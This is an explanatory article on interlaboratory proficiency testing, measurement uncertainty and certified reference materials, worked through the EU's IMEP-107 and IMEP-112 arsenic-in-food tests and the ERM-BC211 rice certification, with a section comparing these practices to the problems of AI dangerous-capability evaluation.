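# Interlaboratory proficiency testing and certified reference materials, and their use for AI hazard evaluation

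## How measurement laboratories check one another

In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same item and an organiser compares the results. Laboratories that test water, food, fuel and blood rely on these comparisons to show that their results are comparable. They also rely on reference materials, which are samples with established properties. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a settled vocabulary for this work, written standards and an international system for deciding whose results to accept. Organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities also need to compare results, but they have much less of this in place.

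Suppose a water company sends bottles of the same tap water to two competent laboratories that use different methods. One reports 9.0 micrograms of lead per litre and the other reports 11.0. If the legal limit is 10, the water passes in one report and fails in the other. Someone then has to decide whether the gap comes from ordinary scatter, a fault in one laboratory, or the two laboratories measuring different things.

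### Measurand, uncertainty and traceability

Different things are a real possibility here. A laboratory that filters the water first measures dissolved lead. A laboratory that adds acid to dissolve the particles measures total lead, which can be higher, and both numbers can be correct. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology publishes the field's standard dictionary, and in its third edition JCGM (2012) defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". The name of a substance is not enough to specify one. Even the length of a steel rod needs a stated temperature, since a rod measured at 23 °C is longer than the same rod at 20 °C. Any definition leaves some detail out, and what it leaves out sets a floor, which JCGM calls definitional uncertainty, below which no laboratory can reduce its doubt however good its instruments are. (A draft of a new edition, ISO/IEC's *International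 vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), was open for public comment until July 2026.)

Measurement uncertainty is a stated range believed to contain the true value, allowing for all known sources of error. Laboratories estimate part of it from the scatter of repeated readings and the rest from other information, such as calibration certificates or the known drift of an instrument. They express the total as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty. They may multiply this by a factor, commonly 2, to get an expanded uncertainty that should cover the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

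With those figures the water company can start to interpret the gap between the two results. If both laboratories state an expanded uncertainty of 1.5, and their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. The observed gap of 2.0 is smaller than that, so the two reports agree, although neither laboratory can tell whether the water meets the limit. If both state 0.3, the uncertainty of the difference is only about 0.4 and the gap is nearly five times as large, so either at least one laboratory has missed a source of error or the measurands differ.

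Agreement between two laboratories is weak evidence if both could be wrong in the same direction, so each needs to link its results to an outside reference. Traceability is an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations linking a result to a common reference. To measure lead, for example, a laboratory might calibrate its instrument with a commercial solution whose maker compared it with Standard Reference Material 3128, a lead solution certified by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each link adds some uncertainty, which the laboratory has to count. Possolo, Bruce and Watters write in *Metrological Traceability*, NIST's guide to the subject, that only a result can be traceable, not a laboratory or an instrument, and that buying the reference solution does not by itself make a result traceable. A traceable result may also be too uncertain to be useful, because the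 definition sets no limit on uncertainty.

Possolo and colleagues also discuss the awkward case of counts. A technician who finds 63 neutrophils among 100 white blood cells might report 63, give or take 8. The arithmetic needs no calibration, but the result depends on a shared standard for what a neutrophil looks like. The International System of Units contains no such standard, so the profession has to supply one, for instance as a varied collection of reference images.

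### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is the closeness of results when the same people repeat a measurement with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place, over a short time. Reproducibility is the closeness of results across different places, operators and measuring systems. Suppose a third laboratory joins the lead study and each of the three takes five readings:

| Laboratory | Readings (micrograms per litre) | Mean |
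|---|---|---|
| A | 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1, 9.2 | 9.0 |
| B | 10.8, 10.9, 11.0, 11.1, 11.2 | 11.0 |
| C | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10.0 |

Within each laboratory the standard deviation is 0.16. That is the repeatability, $s_r$. The three means have a variance of 1.00, of which a tiny part (0.025/5, or 0.005) comes from scatter in the readings, so the variance between laboratories, $s_L^2$, is 0.995. The reproducibility standard deviation combines the two:

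$$s_R = \sqrt{s_r^2 + s_L^2} = \sqrt{0.025 + 0.995} \approx 1.0$$

It is about six times the repeatability. A chemist in laboratory A who looked only at the five readings there would think the result was accurate to a few tenths. A hundred more readings would strengthen that impression without bringing the mean any closer to the true value, because repetition averages out random error but not systematic error, which stays the same from reading to reading. Usually only an outside comparison reveals systematic error.

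A reproducibility figure also depends on what the laboratories were free to vary. JCGM allows them to use different procedures, and recommends that a study specify which conditions changed and which did not. The figure is hard to interpret without that list.

### Quantities that a procedure defines

The amount of lead in a water sample doesn't depend on how it is measured, so two different methods can aim at the same answer. Other quantities, such as the octane rating of petrol, are procedure-defined, meaning they exist only relative to a fixed test procedure.

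The American standards body ASTM (2013) describes the research method. A technician runs the petrol in a standardised single-cylinder engine under fixed operating conditions and records the intensity of the knock, the noise of fuel igniting at the wrong moment. The technician then finds a blend of two primary reference fuels, isooctane (rated 100) and heptane (rated 0), that knocks equally hard. If the matching blend is 95 per cent isooctane by volume, the petrol has a research octane number of 95. ISO's *Petroleum products* (2014) describes the scale as "arbitrary" and notes that the number reflects mild running conditions.

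A second procedure, the motor method, uses the same kind of engine under what BSI's *Petroleum products* calls severe conditions, and gives a second number. Typical commercial fuels rate 88 to 101 by the research method, while *Petroleum products*, the international version of the motor method, gives a range of 80 to 90 for typical motor fuels. Both numbers are valid, and petrol has no single true octane number. A laboratory that built a better engine would be measuring something new rather than measuring octane more accurately. Laboratories can therefore compare results only if they all follow the same written method, which serves as the reference for octane as the kilogram does for mass. Agreement among laboratories does not show whether the number predicts knock in an ordinary car.

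JCGM classes octane numbers as an ordinal scale, which ranks fuels but doesn't give meaning to the size of the differences between them, so a rise from 90 to 92 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 96 to 98. Medicine also has quantities that are defined by the procedure used to measure them. Laboratories measure many enzymes by how fast they drive a reaction under set conditions, and the *Glossary* (2023) from JCTLM, the joint committee on traceability in laboratory medicine, treats the measurement procedure as an essential part of the measurand's definition.

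### What a round robin can establish

A round robin is any study in which several laboratories measure the same item, whatever the purpose. The purpose matters because the same figures, such as the means of 9.0, 10.0 and 11.0 above, support different conclusions depending on what the organiser knew beforehand.

If the organiser prepared the water by weighing in exactly 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre, the results are evidence about the laboratories. C did well, A read low and B read high. This kind of round robin is called proficiency testing, and it scores each laboratory against criteria fixed in advance. The 10.0 is the assigned value, and organisers usually convert each laboratory's distance from it into a standard score.

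Now suppose that all three laboratories have already proved their competence and followed the same new written method. The spread in their results then mostly reflects the method rather than the laboratories' skill, since competent people using it can evidently differ by 2 micrograms. Chemists call such a study a collaborative trial and use it to validate a method before anyone relies on it.

Or suppose that nobody seriously doubts the laboratories or their methods, but the amount of lead in the water is unknown. The organiser can combine the results into an estimate of the lead content, with an uncertainty that reflects their spread. The remaining bottles can then be kept as a reference material, though results this widely spread would make it a poor one.

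The international standard for proficiency testing, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), generally reserves the term for studies that assess laboratories' performance. It excludes validating a method and assigning a value to a material, because for those purposes the competence of the laboratories "must be established in advance". This is a problem for any young field, because an organiser who is unsure of the laboratories, the method and the material all at once can still run a round robin but cannot tell from the results which of the three caused the disagreement.

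### The family of standards

Five documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), two of them issued jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), cover most of this ground:

- ISO/IEC 17025 sets the requirements for competence in testing and calibration laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17043 does the same for organisations that run proficiency tests.
- ISO 13528 gives the statistical methods for those tests, including how to set assigned values and calculate scores.
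- ISO 17034 covers the competence of organisations that produce reference materials.
- ISO 5725 explains how to estimate the trueness, repeatability and reproducibility of a measurement method.

Clause 7.7.2 of ISO/IEC 17025, quoted in Brookman's *External Quality Assurance*, requires a laboratory to monitor its performance against the results of other laboratories "where available and appropriate", through proficiency tests, other comparisons or both. The organiser of a proficiency test must meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025 when it measures its own samples and of ISO 17034 when it prepares them. It may contract out much of the work, but not the design of the scheme, the evaluation of performance or the authorisation of reports, and it must keep participants' identities confidential. Because the requirement to compare results applies only where comparisons are available, a laboratory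 in a field that has none goes without this check.

### Accreditation and mutual recognition

To show others that it follows ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory applies to an accreditation body, which most countries have. Assessors from that body examine the laboratory's staff, equipment, procedures and uncertainty calculations. A successful laboratory is accredited for a stated scope, which may cover testing for lead in water but not in paint. Evaluators from accreditation bodies in other countries check each accreditation body against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Bodies that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, under which they accept one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes this principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". An importer can then rely on a test report from the exporting country without paying for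 a second test.

Two organisations ran the worldwide accreditation arrangements until the end of 2025. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered the certification of products, management systems and people. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced at its launch that it had replaced both on 1 January 2026. It has used the short name Global ACI since April 2026. According to ILAC, members of both organisations backed the merger at a joint assembly in Frankfurt in 2019 but did not formally endorse the new body until October 2024.

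Little changed for laboratories on the day. Existing accreditations stayed valid, and six regional groups continued to support the peer evaluations. The new body has members from 142 countries, according to UKAS. When Germany's accreditation body joined in September 2026, Global ACI (2026) listed proficiency testing and the production of reference materials among the activities for which it recognises German accreditations. The system thus covers the organisations that check laboratories as well as the laboratories. Governments are free to ignore the arrangement, so Global ACI asks regulators to prepare to cite it in their laws and specifications.

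The national metrology institutes at the top of the calibration chains, such as NIST, have a separate arrangement. They measure the same items in key comparisons, publish how closely their results agree, and recognise one another's calibration certificates on that basis.

None of these checks guarantees that a particular result is correct. Possolo and colleagues describe accreditation as a finding of competence and capability only. NIST runs its own accreditation programme but declines to endorse the traceability claims of the laboratories in it. An accredited laboratory can still produce a bad result, and the customer has to decide whether the stated uncertainty is small enough for the purpose.

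### Where AI hazard evaluators stand

An AI evaluator is an organisation or team that tests AI models, here mainly for dangerous capabilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping somebody make a biological weapon. Some evaluators are government institutes, some are independent non-profits, and some work inside the companies that build the models. They typically give the model a set of tasks and report the share it solves. Suppose one evaluator reports that a model solved 30 per cent of its hacking tasks and another reports 55 per cent for the same model. They may have used different tasks or a different scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act in repeated steps. One may have allowed ten times as much computing per task, or counted a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeded. One may have tested a version without safety filters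 while the other tested the public product, which refuses many such requests. Each of these choices changes the measurand, much as filtering does for lead, and a percentage alone does not show which choices were made. Evaluators need a shared standard for what to count, as laboratories do for neutrophil counts.

Evaluators could make their scores comparable by agreeing on one set of tasks, one scaffold and one budget, and treating the score as a quantity defined by the procedure, like octane. But hazard evaluators usually want to know the most that a determined person could get out of a model, and a fixed procedure may fall well short of that. Getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, is called elicitation. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. Chemists have a similar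 problem, since a laboratory that fails to dissolve all the particles in a water sample will report too little lead. They can catch the error by running the same procedure on a certified reference material with a known lead content, but AI evaluators seldom have a model whose dangerous capabilities are already known.

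## Arsenic in rice: one proficiency test from sample to score

In 2009 the European Commission's health directorate was considering a legal limit on inorganic arsenic in food. Rice contains both inorganic and organic forms of arsenic. The inorganic forms are more toxic and can cause cancer, so total arsenic is a crude guide to the risk. But chemists had disagreed for years about whether different laboratories could all measure the same quantity of inorganic arsenic in food. Some argued that each laboratory measured only what its own acid or enzyme extracted. If so, the result was procedure-defined, like an octane rating, and a law would have to prescribe the procedure as well as the limit.

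The directorate asked for a test of laboratories' performance, and the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), organised one called IMEP-107. *IMEP-107* (de la Calle, Linsinger and colleagues, 2010) describes the test in detail, from the sack of rice to the final scores. The test ran under an older guide, but it did much of what the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 17043 now requires.

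### Preparing the samples

ISO/IEC requires the organiser, which it calls the provider, to write a plan before a scheme starts. The plan must cover who will do the work, the expected range of values, the likely sources of error, the statistical analysis and what to do about lost or damaged parcels. The samples should normally resemble what the laboratories handle every day.

For IMEP-107, the University of Aberdeen bought 20 kg of rice locally and screened it for arsenic. JRC staff cooled 10 kg of it with liquid nitrogen, milled it to a powder with particles no larger than 0.25 mm, mixed the powder for half an hour and filled 228 bottles with 20 g each. They picked 31 bottles at random, which Aberdeen used to check that the bottles matched one another and the arsenic would stay stable until the reporting deadline. ISO/IEC now requires an assessment of both in every round.

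Aberdeen supplied the rice, tested the bottles and was one of the expert laboratories whose results set the value participants were scored against. The Technical University of Denmark is listed among the experts and, as DTU Food, among the participants. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. ISO/IEC doesn't forbid it, but the provider must watch for relationships that threaten its impartiality, including those of its staff, and remove or minimise any threat it finds. It must also resist commercial and financial pressure.

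### Recruiting and instructing the laboratories

The JRC invited the EU's national reference laboratories in October 2009 and advertised the round through accreditation networks in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The round was open to any laboratory in the world, and 103 laboratories from 35 countries registered. Of these, 98 reported a result for total arsenic but only 32 reported one for inorganic arsenic, and just eight said they routinely analysed inorganic arsenic in rice.

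Under the 2023 standard, the provider must tell laboratories beforehand how it will set the assigned value and judge performance, what it will keep confidential, and what taking part will cost. It must also tell them to treat the sample like any other and use their normal methods, unless the scheme has a reason to do otherwise. The JRC gave much the same instruction. Each laboratory received one bottle in December 2009, made two or three independent measurements by its usual procedure, and reported the mean with its uncertainty. It also filled in a questionnaire about its methods. The standard allows participants to choose their methods as long as the provider has a procedure for handling results from methods that are not equivalent.

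The laboratories had to correct their results for the water in the rice, but nine did not. One of them, laboratory 67, would have passed on total arsenic with the correction. At least three others seem to have entered their uncertainty as a percentage where the reporting form expected milligrams per kilogram. One left the coverage factor (the multiplier that converts a standard uncertainty to an expanded one) blank because, it said, it did not know what the term meant. A proficiency test catches mistakes like these as well as errors in the chemistry, which is reasonable because either would harm a customer.

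The provider must also plan how to prevent collusion and falsified results, and what to do if it suspects them. It needs a policy on when to disclose the assigned value, so that no participant gains an advantage by learning it early. Collusion is easier in schemes that pass a single item from one laboratory to the next, because participants have months or years to compare results. The JRC sent all its bottles out in the same week and gave each laboratory its own access code for the results website. The rice also came from a supermarket, so participants had no certificate in which to look up its arsenic content. These measures would not stop laboratories from sharing results privately, or from taking more care than usual because they knew they were being tested. Some providers address the second problem by disguising the test sample as a customer's.

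To protect confidentiality, the JRC gave each laboratory a random code number in a private letter. The published report lists the organisations that took part but does not link them to codes. Today, publishing even that list would require the consent of the participants or the customer.

### Setting the assigned value

An organiser can set the assigned value in several ways, and the choice affects what the scores mean.

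The simplest way to set the value is formulation, which means adding a known amount of the substance to a clean sample. The value then doesn't depend on anyone's measurement of the finished sample. This works well for water but less well for rice, because arsenic stirred into flour would probably dissolve more easily than arsenic the plant had taken up, so a laboratory with a weak extraction method could pass.

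A certified reference material comes with a value, an uncertainty and a traceability statement. However, one must already exist for the right food and form of arsenic, and a participating laboratory that recognises the material can look up the value. The provider can instead rely on a single highly regarded laboratory, but the value then depends on that laboratory being right.

The JRC used a group of expert laboratories, seven for total arsenic and six for inorganic. It let them choose their own methods and asked each for a detailed account of its measurement uncertainty. The six results for inorganic arsenic, in milligrams per kilogram, were 0.105, 0.105, 0.099, 0.116, 0.097 and 0.120. The JRC used their mean, 0.107, as the assigned value.

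Its uncertainty has three parts. The experts' results have a standard deviation of 0.0092, and dividing by √6 gives about 0.004 for the uncertainty of their mean. Possible differences between bottles add 0.002 and possible change over time adds 0.005. The parts combine as

$$u(x_{pt}) = \sqrt{0.004^2 + 0.002^2 + 0.005^2} \approx 0.007$$

and doubling this gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.014. The largest part comes from the stability check and not from disagreement among the experts.

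The cheapest option is a consensus of the participants, but a plain average of their results is risky. One laboratory in IMEP-107 reported 28.975 mg/kg of total arsenic, about 170 times the expert value. That result alone would have raised the average of all 92 numerical results by 0.31 mg/kg, nearly twice the expert value. For this reason ISO 13528, the statistical standard for proficiency tests, recommends robust methods, which limit the influence of extreme results. A common one begins with the median and estimates the spread from the typical distance between the results and the median. It replaces any result more than 1.5 spreads away with the value at that limit, averages the adjusted results, and repeats the process until the average stops changing noticeably.

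This procedure gives about 0.106 for the 28 numerical results for inorganic arsenic, compared with 0.114 for the plain average and 0.107 for the experts. In this round, a consensus of participants would therefore have served almost as well as the experts, but the organiser could not have known that without asking the experts. If a provider uses a consensus value, ISO/IEC requires it to estimate the value's uncertainty and recommends having a procedure for checking that the value is valid.

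### How much deviation to allow

The provider also has to decide how far a competent laboratory's result may be from the assigned value. ISO 13528 calls this allowance the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, $\sigma_{pt}$. Experts or a regulator can set it according to what the results are for. It can also come from earlier rounds, a study of the method's precision, a general statistical model or the spread of the participants' own results.

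The JRC's advisory board set the scoring unit at 15 per cent of the assigned value, based on earlier rounds and on what it thought good laboratories could achieve. For inorganic arsenic, the unit was 0.016 mg/kg. A laboratory passed if its result was within two units of the assigned value, so the passing range was about 0.075 to 0.139 mg/kg.

The pass rate depends heavily on this number. The robust spread of the 28 participants' results is about 0.032, twice the board's figure. If the board had used that spread as the allowance and the robust mean as the assigned value, 25 laboratories would have passed instead of 21. If the allowance is calculated from the participants' results, they are being compared with each other, and most will pass however bad the field as a whole is. Fixing the allowance beforehand avoids this, but someone has to know the field well enough to choose it.

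### Four scores for one result

ISO 13528 describes four common scores. Write $x$ for the laboratory's result and $x_{pt}$ for the assigned value, $u$ for a standard uncertainty and $U$ for an expanded one. Then

$$z = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sigma_{pt}} \qquad\qquad z' = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{pt}^2 + u(x_{pt})^2}}$$

$$\zeta = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sqrt{u(x)^2 + u(x_{pt})^2}} \qquad\qquad E_n = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sqrt{U(x)^2 + U(x_{pt})^2}}$$

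A z, z′ or zeta score is acceptable between −2 and 2, unacceptable at 3 or more in either direction, and a warning in between. An En score is acceptable between −1 and 1 and unacceptable outside that range.

Laboratory 18 got two readings for inorganic arsenic, 0.080 and 0.079, and reported an expanded uncertainty of 0.008. Its mean of 0.0795 is 0.0275 below the assigned value, or about 26 per cent. The JRC published its z and zeta scores, and the other two follow from the same figures:

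| Score | Calculation | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | −0.0275 / 0.0161 | −1.7 | acceptable |
| z′ | −0.0275 / √(0.0161² + 0.007²) | −1.6 | acceptable |
| zeta | −0.0275 / √(0.004² + 0.007²) | −3.4 | unacceptable |
| En | −0.0275 / √(0.008² + 0.014²) | −1.7 | unacceptable |

The result is close enough to the assigned value for the board's purposes, but much further from it than the laboratory's own uncertainty allows. The laboratory's two readings agreed almost perfectly, and it may have taken this as a sign of accuracy. If it had reported three times the uncertainty, 0.024, it would have passed on all four scores with the same measurement.

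En is half of zeta when both expanded uncertainties are twice the standard ones, so the limit of 1 for En matches the limit of 2 for zeta. The main practical difference is that En has no warning zone. The z′ score is for assigned values that are themselves rather uncertain. ISO/IEC repeats a rule of thumb from ISO 13528 that the uncertainty of the assigned value is negligible if it is below 0.3 times $\sigma_{pt}$. For inorganic arsenic that threshold is 0.005 and the actual uncertainty was 0.007, so by today's guidance a plain z score was not quite enough. However, recalculating the 28 scores as z′ moves no laboratory to a different category.

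Zeta also has a weakness, because a laboratory can improve its score by reporting a larger uncertainty. Laboratory 96 reported 0.067 for inorganic arsenic, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.24. Its z score of −2.5 was a warning, but its zeta score was an excellent −0.3. De la Calle and colleagues call zeta the most relevant of their two scores, but they also checked whether each laboratory's uncertainty was plausible. They compared its standard uncertainty with that of the assigned value, as a plausible minimum, and with $\sigma_{pt}$, as a plausible maximum. Laboratory 18's uncertainty was below the minimum, and laboratory 96's was far above the maximum. De la Calle and colleagues warn that neither limit is strict, since a customer may be content with a large uncertainty.

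### Who passed, and whether the method mattered

About three quarters of the laboratories passed on z, and fewer than 60 per cent on zeta:

| | Laboratories scored | Acceptable z | Acceptable zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total arsenic | 92 | 71 (77%) | 54 (59%) |
| Inorganic arsenic | 28 | 21 (75%) | 16 (57%) |

The gap between the two columns comes from poor estimates of uncertainty. Forty laboratories based their estimates at least partly on the scatter of repeated readings, which cannot reveal a systematic error. In another eight answers about how uncertainty was estimated, the method was an expert guess.

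The laboratories used a wide range of methods to measure inorganic arsenic. Some extracted the arsenic with water, others with various acids, alkalis or enzymes. They also detected it in different ways. Fourteen of the 28 separated the forms of arsenic by liquid chromatography and measured them with a mass spectrometer, and 11 of those passed on z. Nine turned the arsenic into a gas and measured how much light it absorbed, and seven of those passed, which is almost the same rate. De la Calle and colleagues found no clustering of results by method among either the participants or the experts, and thought it unlikely that so many different methods would agree by chance. They concluded that the measured value of inorganic arsenic in rice does not depend on the method, and that there was no analytical obstacle to discussing a legal limit. The journal paper that followed, *Does the determination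 of inorganic arsenic in rice depend on the method?*, reached the same conclusion about the method.

This is good evidence that the quantity exists independently of the procedure, but weaker evidence that any reasonable procedure will find it. With 28 results spread over a dozen or more recipes, a method whose results were 15 per cent low could easily have gone unnoticed. Laboratory 91 extracted the rice with dilute acid at 95 °C and reported 0.102, very close to the assigned value. It added in the comments box that an official German method, which extracts for two hours at 37 °C, had given it 0.039. The cooler acid probably left most of the arsenic in the rice. So the choice of method could matter a lot in a single laboratory, because an incomplete extraction gives a wrong answer.

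The rice's composition also made the round an easy test of how well laboratories separate inorganic from organic arsenic. About 62 per cent of the arsenic in this sample was inorganic, so a laboratory that counted 1 per cent of the organic arsenic as inorganic would have been wrong by less than 0.001 mg/kg.

### Wheat, spinach and seaweed

The Commission then asked the JRC to try other foods. The next round on arsenic species in plants, IMEP-112, took place in 2011 and covered wheat, spinach and seaweed. Of the 74 laboratories that registered, 65 sent results (De la Calle, Baer and colleagues, 2011, *IMEP-112*). The spinach was a certified material from NIST, and JRC staff rebottled and relabelled it so that participants would not recognise it. Its certificate covered only total arsenic, so seven expert laboratories measured its inorganic arsenic, as they did for the wheat and seaweed.

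The experts did not all agree on seaweed. Five of them reported between 0.161 and 0.205 mg/kg. A sixth reported only that the level was below 0.100 mg/kg, and the seventh's result did not overlap with those of the five. The organisers found that the seventh laboratory had added hydrogen peroxide after heating the sample. Most of the experts with comparable methods had added it before heating, which helps to break the sample down. The organisers thought this difference could explain the laboratory's odd results for seaweed and wheat, so they left those out but kept its spinach result, which showed no such problem. They also left out the sixth laboratory's result, because that laboratory had previously had trouble detecting inorganic arsenic in seafood. The mean of the remaining five results, 0.188 mg/kg, became the assigned value.

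Choosing which experts to believe after seeing their answers is risky, because the ones who remain will agree with each other whether or not they are right. The organisers had a chemical reason for one exclusion and a track record for the other. Of the remaining five experts, two extracted the inorganic arsenic into chloroform and three separated it by chromatography, and using such different methods makes a shared error less likely. But the organisers' statement that the experts agreed to within about 10 per cent applies only to these five, after the results that disagreed had been removed.

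The participants did far worse. Only 6 of the 38 laboratories that reported numerical results for inorganic arsenic in seaweed had an acceptable z score, even though the organisers had widened the allowance to 22 per cent. The results ranged from 0.03 to 42.7 mg/kg. The sample contained 58.3 mg/kg of total arsenic, but only about 0.3 per cent of it was inorganic. A method that counted 1 per cent of the organic arsenic as inorganic would give about 0.77 mg/kg, four times the correct value. Methods that separate organic and inorganic arsenic well enough for rice can therefore fail badly on seaweed.

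The seaweed results also show that a consensus can be wrong. The median of the 38 results is 0.84, more than four times the expert value. If the JRC had used that median as its assigned value, with the same 22 per cent allowance, all six laboratories that passed would have received unacceptable scores, and four others, with results between 0.69 and 0.90, would have passed. Robust statistics protect against a few extreme results but not against a majority that is wrong in the same direction. A careful provider might have noticed the problem, because ISO/IEC expects providers to check that the results form a single, fairly symmetrical peak, and these clearly did not.

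Smaller groups can all be wrong together with no such warning sign. Three laboratories that used the same Chinese standard method reported 9.1, 10.3 and 10.4 mg/kg for the seaweed, each with an uncertainty of about 10 per cent. Their results agreed well but were all about fifty times too high. A scheme consisting of only those three laboratories would have reported excellent comparability. The European standard method was written for seaweed but did no better. Of the three laboratories that the organisers list as using it, two reported 29.4 and 42.7 mg/kg and the third reported less than 0.025 mg/kg. The two with high results had replaced the prescribed detector with a different one. De la Calle and colleagues point out that too few laboratories used these methods for a firm verdict on either standard.

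They nevertheless conclude that inorganic arsenic does not depend on the method in any of the three foods. For seaweed, this is defensible only in a narrow sense. Several unrelated methods give about 0.19 when skilled people use them, so there is probably a real quantity to measure, but most laboratories could not measure it correctly with the methods they had at the time.

### What a pass covers

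In 2010, about three quarters of the participants passed on inorganic arsenic in rice, with an allowance of 15 per cent. With the same allowance, fewer than 60 per cent passed on wheat in a later test. The difficulty was extracting the arsenic from the wheat, since nearly all of it was inorganic and hardly needed separating from other forms. Arsenic can be extracted from rice without hydrogen peroxide, but wheat often needs peroxide in the mixture while it heats. The organisers name six laboratories that left it out and reported too little arsenic. Some others left it out and still passed, perhaps because they used stronger acid or higher temperatures.

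Laboratory 38 in IMEP-112 listed leftover rice from IMEP-107 among its reference materials, so it could check its method on at least one sample with a known value. Its result for total arsenic in the wheat was almost perfect, but its procedure for inorganic arsenic gave a result that was far too low for wheat (0.037, against an assigned value of 0.170) and one that was more than a hundred times too high for seaweed (24.7, against 0.188). A good result on rice could not have predicted either error, because rice is not a demanding test of extraction or separation.

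Pass rates for different samples are also hard to compare because the allowance changes. About three quarters of the laboratories passed on inorganic arsenic in spinach, a higher share than for wheat. The organisers acknowledge that part of the difference comes from the wider allowance for spinach, which they set at 25 per cent because the concentration was low and the experts had disagreed.

### After the scores

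The ISO/IEC standard requires the final report to explain how the provider set the assigned value and the allowance, and to give every participant's results. Where it suits the scheme's aims, the provider must also comment on likely causes of error and suggest improvements. The provider must have separate public procedures for complaints and appeals, and people who had no part in the disputed decision must make or approve the ruling. The standard does not require the provider to punish a laboratory that fails, and the laboratory, its customers and its accreditation body decide what happens next.

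Organisers sometimes have to decide whether to score a result. In IMEP-112, one laboratory's total arsenic result for wheat matched the assigned value for seaweed, and its result for seaweed was close to the value for wheat. The JRC assumed that the laboratory had mixed the two up and gave it no score for either. This kept the apparent mix-up out of the statistics, but it was lenient, since a customer who received the wrong sample's result would have been badly misled.

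The Joint Research Centre later reused samples from the proficiency tests to validate a single method for inorganic arsenic. The test items included the IMEP-107 rice and the IMEP-112 wheat, which were first used to assess laboratories. Because both materials now had assigned values, they could also help to assess the method. The Centre chose 13 laboratories that already had experience with the technique.

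The EU later set limits on inorganic arsenic in Regulation 2015/1006, which *Arsenic in Portuguese Rice* summarises as 0.20 mg/kg for white rice and 0.10 mg/kg for rice used in baby food. The passing range in IMEP-107, 0.075 to 0.139 mg/kg, includes the baby-food limit. Leaving aside the correction for moisture, two laboratories could both have passed and still disagreed about whether the same rice was legal in baby food. A passing range that is suitable for assessing what laboratories can do may be too wide for enforcing a legal limit.

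A year after the regulation, the Joint Research Centre (2016) ran another round on rice for official control laboratories. It again let them choose their method, but this time it sent them a certified rice flour.

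## Rice flour with a certified arsenic content: how a reference material is made

A laboratory that has a certified rice flour can check its arsenic method without waiting for the next proficiency test. The 2016 round used Standard Reference Material 1568b, a rice flour from NIST that the Joint Research Centre rebottled. By then the Centre also had its own certified rice, ERM-BC211. *The certification of the mass fractions of total arsenic, dimethylarsinic acid* (Boertz, Emteborg and colleagues, 2012) describes how the Centre's institute in Geel, Belgium, produced it. ERM-BC211 has certified values for total arsenic, inorganic arsenic and dimethylarsinic acid (DMA), the main organic form of arsenic in rice. Each value has to hold for every bottle and for years, so the institute had to do more than measure the arsenic.

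### Choosing and processing the rice

The Centre chose the rice after a feasibility study of ten samples because it was high in both total arsenic and DMA. About 48 per cent of its arsenic is inorganic, compared with 62 per cent in the IMEP-107 rice, so it is a slightly harder test of a laboratory's ability to separate inorganic from organic arsenic.

The University of Aberdeen bought the rice and sent it to Geel. Staff there milled about 25 kg of it at roughly −190 °C, in a mill with titanium surfaces, and kept the particles smaller than 0.125 mm. They milled the coarse remainder again and ended up with 21 kg. They mixed the flour for several hours, dried it to below 5 per cent water and filled 1,558 bottles with 10 g each. A contractor then sterilised the bottles with gamma rays.

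This processing makes the rice more uniform but less like an ordinary sample. Boertz and colleagues warn that a laboratory may extract arsenic from their fine powder more or less easily than from rice it has milled itself. This concerns commutability, which is whether a reference material behaves like real samples across different methods.

A producer can also add the substance to the food. JRC's *Certification of the mass fraction of cereulide toxin in cooked rice* describes a newer material for which staff turned milled cooked rice into a slurry, added a bacterial toxin, freeze-dried the mixture and milled it again.

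### Testing whether the bottles match

The certified value describes the whole batch, so the staff in Geel checked whether arsenic content varied between bottles. They divided the batch into 15 groups, took one bottle at random from each group, and measured three portions from each selected bottle. They measured the portions in random order so that they could distinguish instrument drift from a change in arsenic content over the course of filling. The instrument drifted slightly on the first day of the inorganic arsenic measurements, but they found no trend in the order of filling.

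Repeated measurements differ even when the bottles are identical. Analysis of variance separates the two effects by comparing the scatter among bottle averages with the scatter among portions from the same bottle. For total arsenic, portions from the same bottle had a standard deviation of 4.45 per cent. Averages of three portions would therefore scatter by 4.45/√3, or 2.57 per cent, even if every bottle had exactly the same content. The actual averages scattered by about 2.81 per cent. Subtracting the variances leaves the part that belongs to the bottles:

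$$s_{bb} = \sqrt{2.81^2 - 2.57^2} \approx 1.1\%$$

An excess this small is not statistically significant, and a less careful producer might have called the batch homogeneous and left the term out. Boertz and colleagues consider significance beside the point, because what matters is whether the differences are large enough to affect the certified uncertainty. They also calculated the largest difference between bottles that the noise in their measurements could have hidden:

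$$u^*_{bb} = \frac{4.45}{\sqrt{3}} \times \left(\frac{2}{30}\right)^{1/4} \approx 1.3\%$$

The 30 is the number of degrees of freedom, two for each of the 15 bottles. They used the larger of the two figures, 1.3 per cent. A producer with an imprecise method therefore has to accept a wider uncertainty, even if the bottles are identical.

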